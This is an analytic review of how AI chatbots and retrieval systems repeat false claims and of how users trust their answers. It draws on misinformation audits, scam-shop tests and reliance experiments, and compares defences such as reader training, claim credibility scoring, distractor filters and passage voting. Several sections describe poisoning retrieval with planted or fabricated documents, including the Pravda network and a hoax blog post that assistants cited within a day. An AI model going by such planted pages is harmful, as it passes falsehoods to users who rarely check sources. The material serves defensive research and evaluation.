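NewsGuard's figures are easy to misread because it has scored refusals in different ways. In its June 2024 audit, which covered only Russian disinformation, NewsGuard counted the 144 refusals among 570 responses as free of misinformation, according to a summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Later audits reported a "fail rate" that combines refusals with false answers. A heading in NewsGuard's press release (2025) includes the words "average fail rate doubles", but by that definition the rate fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, and the release gives both numbers.

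NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT running on GPT-5.2, together repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. That is lower than the comparable rate of 35% in August 2025 but almost the same as the 28.5% in June 2025. Each audit tested ten claims, so the drop since August could easily be chance. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2026 but didn't include a rate in its public summary.

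*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a more recent audit, also counts refusals as failures. It reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk claims that favour China 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arises mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, so the 53% doesn't show that false pages mislead them more easily. A business that builds on one of these models would still have reason to care about censorship.

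NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, since AI developers use its data to train and restrict their models. This is a reason to look at the full breakdown before the headline, though not to dismiss the audits.

### Topics with few pages

In February 2026, a BBC technology journalist published a blog post calling himself the world's best hot-dog-eating tech reporter, based on an event that never took place. Within 24 hours, leading AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, were citing the post as fact, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*.

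The journalist needed no network of websites or technical skill because he had chosen a subject that no other page covered. Nothing contradicted his post or competed with it for the top of the results. The best answer an assistant could have given was that the only evidence came from his own blog. One joke about one person can't provide a failure rate, and false claims on more serious subjects would usually have to compete with other pages. But very few pages cover many ordinary subjects, such as a local business or a minor product.

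*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes an audit in which Podqi asked three chatbots shopping questions about some 151 brands, such as where to buy a brand or which regional websites it has. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. These sites impersonated real retailers, took over the names of defunct ones or sold counterfeits. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site.

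Podqi sells brand protection, so it benefits when retailers worry about fake shops. It also chose the brands and the questions, and some questions made risky answers more likely. For example, if a brand has no regional websites, the only correct answer to a request for a list of them is "none", and an impostor may be the only site that matches. The 5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk an average shopper faces. The differences between brands and between questions are more useful, since Podqi had less reason to shape them. Smaller brands had the worst results, and questions about regional websites were among those most likely to bring up risky sites.

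### Whether published corrections make the difference

The hot-dog post and the fake shops suggest that assistants may do well when reliable pages already address the exact claim and badly when the misleading page is nearly alone, which could also explain the other audits' findings. NewsGuard makes a similar point when it blames "data voids where only the malign actors offer information". When good pages are scarce, an assistant is less likely to find good evidence, even if the model is as good as ever at weighing what it finds.

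All six chatbots corrected the story about the Ukrainian monastery, which news organisations had covered widely. In August 2025, by contrast, six of ten chatbots repeated a fabricated claim that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared his compatriots to a flock of sheep. The Decoder traces the claim to the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites. Few outlets outside Moldova are likely to have checked such a quotation, so the chatbots would have found little to contradict the network's copies. Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's sites directly in March 2025, but then began to cite the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

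Language may matter for the same reason. Euronews (2025) mentions a test in which the French company Mistral's chatbot repeated false information about France and its president 58% of the time in English but 31% in French. Presumably, French journalists had written more about those claims than English-language journalists had. Mistral pointed to a difference between its assistants with web search and those without, so the gap may not be due to language alone.

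Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found more direct support. In a working paper described by NPR, he found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were abundant and reliable ones sparse. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data, so corrections can help even when the model doesn't find them through search.

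The chatbots may have done fairly well in NPR's audit partly because refutations were already available. NewsGuard had written fact checks of all 15 stories, and some of the stories were seven months old, which gave other journalists time to refute them. NewsGuard's own audits tend to use claims that are still spreading, so the age of the claims could explain some of the difference in results, although NPR's audit also left out the malicious prompts.

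Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, came closest to testing the effect of a correction. It asked chatbots about fake images and false claims in circulation, published its fact checks and asked the same questions again. Some models corrected themselves and cited the fact check, but others still gave misinformation. The citations make it likely that publication caused at least some of the improvement. The other models either didn't find the correction or didn't give it enough weight, and their answers alone can't show which. Full Fact also had no comparison group of claims that it left unchecked, so some answers might have improved anyway.

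A published correction is evidently not always enough, and a test by Shah and Ozgur gives another reason to doubt that scarcity is the whole explanation. On the invented web they built, GPT-5 usually failed even though true articles on the same question were available. The test put the false article at the top of the results, whereas on the real web a widely reported correction may rank first. Abundant corrections might therefore work mainly by changing what the assistant reads first.

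Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from October 2026, reports on 22 questions that the charity put to leading models every day for ten weeks. None of the models repeated the core misinformation behind the sensitive civic questions, including those on topics such as asylum support that British fact-checkers have covered for years. But the models sometimes presented old information as current, or treated a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

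TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, names the models as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples of their errors. Several gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, but it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

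Plenty of correct pages about the prime minister were available. A page with the £8.86 rate is an out-of-scope passage, like the one that gives California's minimum wage for the wrong year. Fact-checkers have little reason to rebut a page that was accurate when it appeared, so the assistant has to notice the date itself. Some of these errors may not have involved a page at all, since a model that answers from memory without searching would give the same outdated figure.

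## How people's trust changes as answers improve

An outdated figure for asylum payments does harm only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Whether a better system leaves people better informed therefore depends on how many of its remaining errors they notice, and they may check less carefully as the answers improve.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) follows human factors research in defining trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice. Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. They can measure reliance by counting how often people accept an answer as correct, as *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) did. The two can differ, since a payroll clerk who says in a survey that she distrusts chatbots may still copy $10.00 from one into a payslip.

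Trust is warranted when people accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two rates to measure this. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. Someone who always agrees with the AI scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance.

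*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) uses a formal model to show that people do best if they follow the AI whenever it is more likely than they are to be right. Relying on it less or more than that reduces accuracy. The best level of reliance rises as the AI improves, so relying more on a better system can be sensible.

### Counting the errors that people accept

The share of questions on which a user ends up accepting a wrong answer is:

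accepted errors = error rate × share of errors the user fails to catch

In this invented example, a newer system makes half as many errors, but its users have become less careful:

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20% | 10% |
| Share of wrong answers not caught | 30% | 70% |
| Accepted errors | 6% | 7% |

Better accuracy reduces accepted errors as long as the error rate falls by a larger factor than the missed share rises. Here the error rate halves, so accepted errors would have fallen if the missed share had stayed below 60%. The missed share also can't exceed 100%, so if the newer system's error rate were below 6%, its users would accept fewer errors than before even if they checked nothing.

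Right answers matter too, and the newer system gives ten more per 100 questions. When users who catch an error are left with no answer, the newer system is worse only if an accepted error does more than ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. If they always go on to find the right answer, they finish with 94 right answers using the older system and 93 using the newer one, but the newer one leaves them 11 fewer answers to correct.

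### Errors with a genuine citation

Plausible distractors cause errors that are hard to catch because the cited page exists and contains the claim. A user who checks for those two things will catch an invented reference but not an answer based on a distractor. If the page is about another year, the user has to notice the date, and if the page itself is wrong, the user needs another source to find the mistake.

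As systems improve, distractor errors may make up more of the errors that remain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system makes unsupported claims on 15% of questions, of which users miss a fifth, and distractor errors on 5%, of which they miss three fifths. Users then accept errors on 6% of questions, 3% from each kind, and miss 30% of all errors. If a new version cuts unsupported claims to 2% and leaves distractor errors at 5%, users who are exactly as careful as before miss 49% of errors but accept errors on only 3.4% of questions. A rise in the share of errors missed therefore doesn't prove that users are becoming complacent. The share of questions on which they accept an error can rise only if they become less careful or some kind of error becomes more common.

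### What citations do to trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants saw text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some were told that AI had produced the text, and others saw it presented as ordinary search results. The AI label lowered trust on average, and adding references raised it. Broken or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones.

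The effect of references was statistically significant on only three of the nine topics. The experiment also measured trust and willingness to share, not whether people accepted wrong answers. But people who trusted the AI results more spent less time evaluating them, so trust may affect how carefully people check.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two anonymous models with web search. People tended to prefer the answer with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, and people may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons. Still,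 a developer who trained a model on such votes might reward it for citing pages whether or not they support the claim.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional model that was right half the time. The responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links.

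| Response included | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

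The best format depends on how accurate the system is. The formats in the last two rows would give users the same overall accuracy if the system were right about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, the same rates would give users 74% accuracy with explanations and links, and 69% with links alone. With explanations, users would accept slightly more wrong answers (7.7% of all answers against 6.8%) but reject far fewer right ones. This assumes that people would respond to a 90% accurate system as they did to one that was right half the time.

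The links helped partly because they led to real and mostly accurate pages, which could contradict a wrong answer. A distractor supports the wrong answer, so linking to one might make people more likely to accept the error. None of these experiments paired a wrong answer with a genuine page that supports it. Several studies reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) also planted the error in the AI's answer rather than in its source.

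### How often people check

Kim and colleagues' participants opened a link in about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. *Show me the evidence* (2026) therefore suggests that the links may have helped more through the credibility of the sites than through their content, but the data point to a larger role for clicking. When the model was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they had links but ignored them, and 19.5% if they had none. The quarter of cases with a click account for more than half of the overall gain from having links, although the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Participants who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time.

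Outside the laboratory, people seem to check sources less when they see an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

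Google called the methodology flawed and the queries unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *google disputes pew study showing ai overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the summaries, because Google shows them more often for full questions, which a sentence or two can sometimes answer. Whatever caused the difference between pages, a click rate of 1% means very few users compared the summary with its sources.

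Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested what happens when a system that has been reliable goes wrong. Their 917 participants answered questions about news and history in three rounds, with access to the videos that contained the answers. Some also had an assistant running on Gemini 3 Flash. For one group, it was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third. These are the accuracy figures for videos of one to five minutes, some of them calculated from the differences that Møller and colleagues report:

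| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86.2% | 49.6% |
| Helpful assistant | 93.3% | 85.0% |
| Misleading assistant | 81.1% | 17.1% |

Participants who relied on the helpful assistant without watching the video did almost as well as those who watched without an assistant, and they saved time. When the assistant was misleading, participants who didn't watch did very badly. Yet average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition. Some people did become suspicious. After asking the assistant, participants checked 13.8% of answers against the video when the assistant was misleading, compared with 9.9% when it was helpful. For videos under a minute, they checked 15.7% with the misleading assistant and 7.9% with the helpful one.

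Participants chose whether to watch the videos, so those who did may differ from those who didn't. The test was also easier than one with distractors because the videos contradicted the wrong answers, so participants could catch them just by checking the source.

### Whether better systems make people careless

In the same experiment, participants relied on the assistant more and watched it less from one round to the next, even though the study took only about 20 minutes. Growing familiarity with the task could partly explain this. Over a longer period, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. On difficult problems, AI use rose from 50.0% to 74.0%, while confidence in verifying the results fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. The surveys don't show whether people accepted more errors.

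Theory gives two reasons to expect people to take less care as answers improve. One is that better AI gives them less incentive to pay attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model of this effect, in which a better algorithm can lead to a worse combined result from the person and the AI. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. According to Big Think, those with the higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé and did worse than those with the lower-quality one.

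The other reason is that people find rare things harder to spot, even when they are trying. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), data labellers missed a larger share of targets when the targets were rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items were targets. If the same is true of AI errors, people would miss a larger share of them as systems improve and errors become rarer, even if they put the same effort into checking.

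Research on older kinds of automation is divided on whether people get worse at catching errors as a system becomes more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, however, people trusted the more reliable system more and accepted its correct advice more often, but rejected wrong advice at the same rate. If people accept 30% of wrong answers at either level of reliability, halving the error rate from 20% to 10% also halves the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, from 6% to 3%.

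Users can also learn from errors, provided they see them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. If they expected the tool to keep performing as before, each chance was worth the success rate times $0.50:

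| Errors seen | Average bid | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Bids fell by only about $0.06 when the expected reward fell by $0.20. The average bid was below the expected reward in all three groups, and the gap was widest for the best tool, so people appeared to underuse the AI most when it was most reliable. Caution about losing money could explain part of this. Participants also had to write their own prompts, which may have made them doubt that they would do as well as the examples.

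These participants saw every result, including a summary of the failures. But someone who takes a wrong wage from a real website may never find out, so people learn little from errors caused by distractors. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* found that trust didn't follow changes in an automated aid's reliability, even with immediate feedback.

### Disagreement, uncertainty and friction

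An assistant could help users by showing them where its evidence conflicts. Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% when the explanations were consistent. For example, one response included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed put the share at about half. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

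People often don't know what to do when sources conflict. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) showed participants separate AI assessments of a vehicle, one based on its image and one on its specifications. Displaying disagreement between the two did not change participants' decisions, even though it contained information about likely errors. Displaying agreement made them follow the advice more. Several copies of the same false page could have the same effect, because they would look like agreement between sources.

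In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), disagreement within a panel of AI advisers helped people keep their own correct answers but didn't reliably make their decisions more accurate. When an AI summary of a product conflicted with user reviews in *First Impressions* (2026), 80.6% of participants still felt they had enough information, down from 89.3%. An assistant that shows a conflict probably also needs to explain it, for instance by pointing out that two wage figures differ because one is for 2015 and the other for 2016.

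Expressing uncertainty can also lower trust in good answers. Trust fell when Li and Aral highlighted passages in which the AI had low confidence, and fell by less when they highlighted high-confidence passages as well. A warning can't help if the system doesn't detect that it has been misled, and the agents in Shah and Ozgur's invented worlds stayed confident as their accuracy collapsed. The rise in entropy that Lee and colleagues measured might be a better trigger for a warning.

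Some designs add friction to slow users down on purpose. A common method, cognitive forcing, makes users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. It can reduce overreliance, but people find such designs less useful than faster ones, as *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes from earlier research. The details of the design seem to matter only a little. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people judged AI-written plans and drafts more accurately with a design focused on assumptions than with one focused on what-if questions, but the effect was small.

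Some designs may avoid the trade-off. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of presenting an AI fact-checking assistant. With one exception, the ones that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. The exception raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and left it roughly unchanged when the AI was wrong (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it).

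*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that checking could be a routine that doesn't depend on trust. If people check a fixed share of answers however good the system seems, the share of errors they miss need not rise as errors become rarer, and the number they accept falls along with the error rate. The drawback is that each remaining error takes more checks to find. With a perfect check, a user checks an average of five answers to find one error when 20% are wrong, and 50 when 2% are wrong.

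### When checking less is reasonable

Once errors are rare enough, checking every answer takes more time than it saves. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches every error, while an uncaught error wastes 15 minutes. Checking saves time only if the error rate is above 2/15, or about 13%. If the system has a 20% error rate, the user should check every answer, which takes two minutes per question. If the error rate falls to 10%, the user should stop checking and lose an average of 1.5 minutes per question to errors. The user then saves half a minute per question, even though they accept wrong answers to 10% of questions instead of none.

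Møller and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison. For people who would otherwise have answered without watching the longer videos, access to the assistant improved accuracy as long as the assistant was wrong on fewer than about 52% of questions. People who would have watched the videos saved time by relying on the assistant, but their accuracy never improved.

People also reject good advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems played quizzes together. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to correct a wrong answer with the AI's help, while the AI led them to abandon a right answer 1.7% of the time. On harder material, people often accepted bad advice too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on questions where the AI had low confidence, people adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when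 it was wrong. Their reliance depended only weakly on accuracy in the cases where their judgement mattered most.

The argument for checking less depends on users knowing roughly how often the system is wrong on their kind of question. An assistant that is right 95% of the time overall may be much less accurate on minimum wages that change every January, and a user who has seen only its general performance would have no reason to check those answers more. The argument also depends on the user being the one harmed by an error. A payroll clerk saves two minutes by not checking the minimum wage, but if the figure is too low, the employee is underpaid.

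## Whether robustness can be trained or built in separately

People miss many of the errors that distractors cause, so developers also try to prevent them by training the reader model to resist distractors or by building safeguards around it. The results of these methods help decide between the three views. If a method raises accuracy with distractors present but leaves accuracy without them unchanged, robustness and ability are at least partly separate. If both rise, the method may have made the system better at reading, which is consistent with the protection view.

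A method can also raise A1 but lower A0. A method that gains ten points under distractors and loses two on clean questions is worth using if more than one question in six comes with an effective distractor, according to the formula for the exposure rate at which two systems tie.

The clearest evidence so far that robustness can be trained separately comes from a reranker that Liu and colleagues trained for questions containing a mistake. Its new scoring method for documents improved accuracy on those questions and hardly changed it on the original ones. Prompts have achieved less. The reminders that Dong and colleagues tried offered limited protection, and the instruction that Wang and colleagues tested led to the loss of many correct answers.

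### Training the reader model

Lee and colleagues built a training set from general material on mathematics, coding, science and conversation. Some items contained only a question and its answer. Others added a distractor, a hint with useful background, or both. They used this set to train three open models in several ways:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce a given answer together with the reference that supports it.
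- In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the model made three attempts at each question. Another model judged the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely.
- In the last method, the model also earned a reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful passage in a marked part of its reasoning.

The extra reward is meant to fix a weakness of the outcome reward. Suppose a model answers $9.00 on one attempt because it found the right page, and on another guesses $9.00 after misreading every page. Both attempts get the same outcome reward, but the first gets a higher extra reward.

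The table shows scores with hard negatives in the prompt. The first column is the harmonic mean over all 11 test sets. The others are ordinary averages over the three retrieval sets.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, all sets | Qwen3-4B, retrieval | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-30B, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 26.5 | 18.4 | 48.3 |
| Special prompt | 25.0 | 27.7 | 17.1 | 52.8 |
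| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 30.4 |
| Outcome reward | 31.5 | 27.4 | 36.1 | 51.4 |
| Both rewards | 33.4 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 53.2 |

Fine-tuning made all three models worse at retrieval tasks, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting what they had learned. But Amiraz and colleagues improved a model by fine-tuning it on distracting passages. The choice of training data and targets probably matters more than the general method.

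Reinforcement learning worked better, but the overall average overstates its benefit for retrieval. Qwen3-4B gained 8.8 points across all the sets but only 3.2 on the retrieval sets. The 8-billion-parameter model gained far more on retrieval, but it did better with the outcome reward alone than with both rewards. A special prompt helped Qwen3-30B almost as much on retrieval as the best training did.

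Training with both rewards raised the overall average by 19.3 points for the model that started lowest, 8.8 for the next and 2.8 for the one that started highest. This fits the protection view's prediction that separate training matters less as models improve, but the evidence comes from only three models, all with 30 billion parameters or fewer.

Some of the figures are doubtful. The untrained Qwen3-4B starts at 24.6 here, but the main results list 32.7 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the version that the appendix says was trained. If 32.7 is the right starting point, almost all of this model's gain disappears. With random documents as distractors, the reported average after training with both rewards is 55.5, but the 11 scores in that row have a harmonic mean of about 44.7. That is still an improvement on 35.7, but on the retrieval sets the arithmetic mean fell from 58.2 to 57.7.

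The researchers made most of the hard negatives for testing in the same way as those for training, so part of the gain could come from familiarity with one style of distractor. The retrieval sets may be an exception. If their hard negatives come from the original test sets, the retrieval columns would be the better guide to how well the training transfers.

The gains came from more correct answers, not more abstentions, but accuracy also rose on clean inputs. The training is therefore useful, but it is not good evidence that robustness is separate from ability.

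In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for robustness in particular parts of the network. They measured which neurons (the network's individual units) contributed most to Llama-3-8B's answers when it read relevant passages and when it read irrelevant ones. They identified about 7,000 neurons in each case, and 6,240 were the same in both. They then trained 230 selected neurons and the three layers with the highest density of neurons linked to irrelevant passages. The model first learned to produce nothing when the passages were useless, then to extract the useful part when the retrieved results mixed useful and useless material.

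Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 79.2% to 86.7% when the retrieved passages contained the answer and from 20.4% to 25.8% when they did not. Accuracy on two other question sets also rose in both cases, with the larger gain when the answer was present. The model seems to have become better at reading passages in general. The irrelevant passages were ordinary search results, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would resist a passage containing a false answer.

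### Scoring each claim for credibility

A developer can change a safeguard outside the reader without retraining the reader itself. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, built one that assesses documents claim by claim:

1. A language model turns each sentence into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (California, minimum wage on 1 January 2015, $9.00).
2. Another model scores each triple's credibility from 0 to 10. It judges from its own knowledge whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them holds.
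3. When a question arrives, the system combines credibility with similarity to the question, and keeps the triples with the highest combined scores.
4. A model picks a triple to add to the question, and the system searches the triples again. It follows several promising chains at once and stops extending a chain that is sufficient to answer the question.
5. The reader answers from the finished chains or from the documents they came from.

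The combined score, with the weights that worked best in development, is:

reliability = 0.4 × similarity + 0.6 × credibility

Here is how it might treat three claims about the minimum wage, with invented values and both factors on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Claim | Similarity | Credibility | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.00 on 1 January 2015 (gold) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| $10.00 on 1 January 2015 (false) | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
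| $10.00 on 1 January 2016 (out-of-scope) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The false claim scores lower, but the gold claim and the out-of-scope claim score nearly the same because both are true, so the model that picks the triples still has to check the date.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions from each of three sets that require combining facts. For each question, a language model wrote a false document supporting a wrong answer. These are the shares of exactly correct answers with Llama-3-8B as the reader:

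| Setting | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, nothing planted | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Plain retrieval, one false document | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Low-scoring documents removed | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG, credibility scored by a model | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, correct credibility labels | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

The last three rows also include the false document. For the last row, the researchers gave every Wikipedia document a score of 10 and every planted document a score of 1. Its figures are an upper bound because a real system has no such labels. Without them, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 40.3%, only 1.7 points higher than scoring whole documents and leaving out the bad ones, though the gap was larger on the other two datasets.

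With correct labels, ReliableRAG did better with a false document present than plain retrieval did without one. Building chains of facts must therefore help with these questions apart from any resistance to false claims. The published tables give ReliableRAG's accuracy only with planted documents present, so readers cannot tell how much of its gain comes from resisting false claims and how much from better handling of questions that need several facts.

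The system also depends on how capable its models are. The model that scored credibility rated a triple from Wikipedia above one from a planted document about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect model wouldn't reach 100%, because planted documents also contain true statements. In a simplified version without the chains, a stronger scoring model raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%. Replacing Llama-3-8B with Gemma-7B as the model that picks triples lowered accuracy from 53.4% to 21.2%, even with correct labels. Plain retrieval scored 19.3%, so a weak model in one step removed nearly all the protection. These comparisons favour the protection view, because the same design works much better with more capable models.

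ReliableRAG increases the number of correct answers, unlike a filter that abstains. But every planted document asserted a false answer, so the tests don't cover out-of-scope passages. Because the scoring model relies on what it learned in training, it could also rate a true page as unreliable if the facts have changed since then, as with a new minimum wage.

### Rejecting documents that seem to conflict

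*Sieve and Sage* describes a filter that works without access to the right answer. A classifier with 149 million parameters takes the question and five retrieved documents together as input and estimates the probability that one is a distractor. If the probability is at least 50%, the system abstains without calling the language model. Otherwise the language model, which has 8 billion parameters, answers the question, or abstains if the documents don't contain the answer. Because many questions never reach the language model, the system can be up to twice as fast as one in which a large model makes every decision.

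The tests used three kinds of distractor. A conflicting document replaces the right answer with a wrong one, a negated document mentions the right answer but denies it, and an adversarial document makes a similar claim about a different subject. The classifier trained only on conflicting documents, so the other two kinds test whether its training generalizes.

The following results come from 491 sets of documents for medical exam questions. The comparison system, DTA-chatQA, is a single language model trained to abstain. The figures are partly calculated from published rates.

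| Documents | Outcome | DTA-chatQA | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the answer, no distractor (116 sets) | Right | 54 | 46 |
| | Wrong | 52 | 54 |
| | Abstained | 10 | 16 |
| Lack the answer or include a distractor (375 sets) | Answered | 267 | 86 |
| | Abstained | 108 | 289 |

On clean sets, the filtered system gave eight fewer right answers and about as many wrong ones. All of its advantage came from the other 375 sets, where it answered far less often. The accuracy A0 fell from about 47% to 40%.

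Filtering loses more correct answers than these eight. Every set with a distractor also includes a document with the right answer, but the scoring rule counts any answer on such a set as an error, even a correct one. In a small test, the ordinary language model whose accuracy fell to 22.8% with a conflicting document was right 24.6% of the time with an adversarial one and 49.1% with a negated one. At those rates, an unfiltered model would correctly answer about 70 of the 216 sets with a distractor, and a perfect filter would lose all of those answers. That may be acceptable for a medical question, since a doctor can look further after an abstention. Abstaining is a poor choice when the distractor is an out-of-scope passage, which rarely misleads a model that also has the gold passage.

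The classifier did transfer to the other kinds of distractor, but this may be partly because it learned to recognise machine-written text. A language model wrote the distractors of all three kinds, and versions of the classifier adapted to other scientific fields flagged at least 95% of the medical sets that contained an adversarial document, even though these documents don't contradict anything. Recognising machine-written text would be little use on the web, where many accurate pages are machine-written too.

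The system's performance also depended on the type and number of documents it received. Before it was adapted to scientific documents, it detected only half of the conflicting medical document sets. On a set of general questions, the share of correct decisions (right answers and proper abstentions) fell from 79.6% to about 66% when the system received three or seven documents instead of the five it had trained on.

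To recover some of the lost answers, the system can remove each document in turn and rerun the classifier. If a set passes without one of its documents, the remaining four go to the language model. This reportedly raised accuracy on flagged sets from 24.7% to 86.7% on one collection and from 38.0% to 94.3% on another. The starting figures are puzzling, since the system had abstained on every one of these sets.

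The procedure is also limited because a filter that detects conflict can't identify which side is right. When it repairs the set, it tends to keep the majority claim. If four pages give the 2015 wage as $9.00 and one gives it as $10.00, only removing the $10.00 page ends the disagreement. If the set has four copies of a false page and one true page, only removing the true page does. With one page on each side, removing either ends it.

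### Letting each passage vote

Another approach explicitly counts how many passages support an answer, and comes with a proof of how much tampering the count can withstand. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), has the language model answer from each passage separately. It sets aside the passages that give no answer, then combines the remaining answers, for example by counting the keywords they share. A false passage can therefore corrupt the answer drawn from it, but not the answers drawn from other passages.

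A simple vote shows how the guarantee works. Suppose nine passages yield an answer, six giving $9.00 and three giving $10.00. At worst, corrupting a passage takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up. One corrupted passage makes the count 5 to 4, so $9.00 still wins. Two make it 4 to 5, and $10.00 wins. In general, if the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the winner is safe from k corrupted passages as long as

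n₁ − k > n₂ + k, which means k < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

The guarantee holds whatever the corrupted passages contain, so it covers distractors nobody has thought of yet. A trained model or classifier has no such guarantee, because its developers can only report how it did on the distractors they tried. Voting also removes the effect of passage order that Wang and colleagues found.

However, the guarantee is only that the winning answer won't change, not that it is correct. If most of the original passages are outdated, the vote protects the outdated answer. The guarantee also holds only if the number of bad passages stays within a limit. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, copies of a false claim often displaced the correct passage, and a vote among such results would have selected the false claim.

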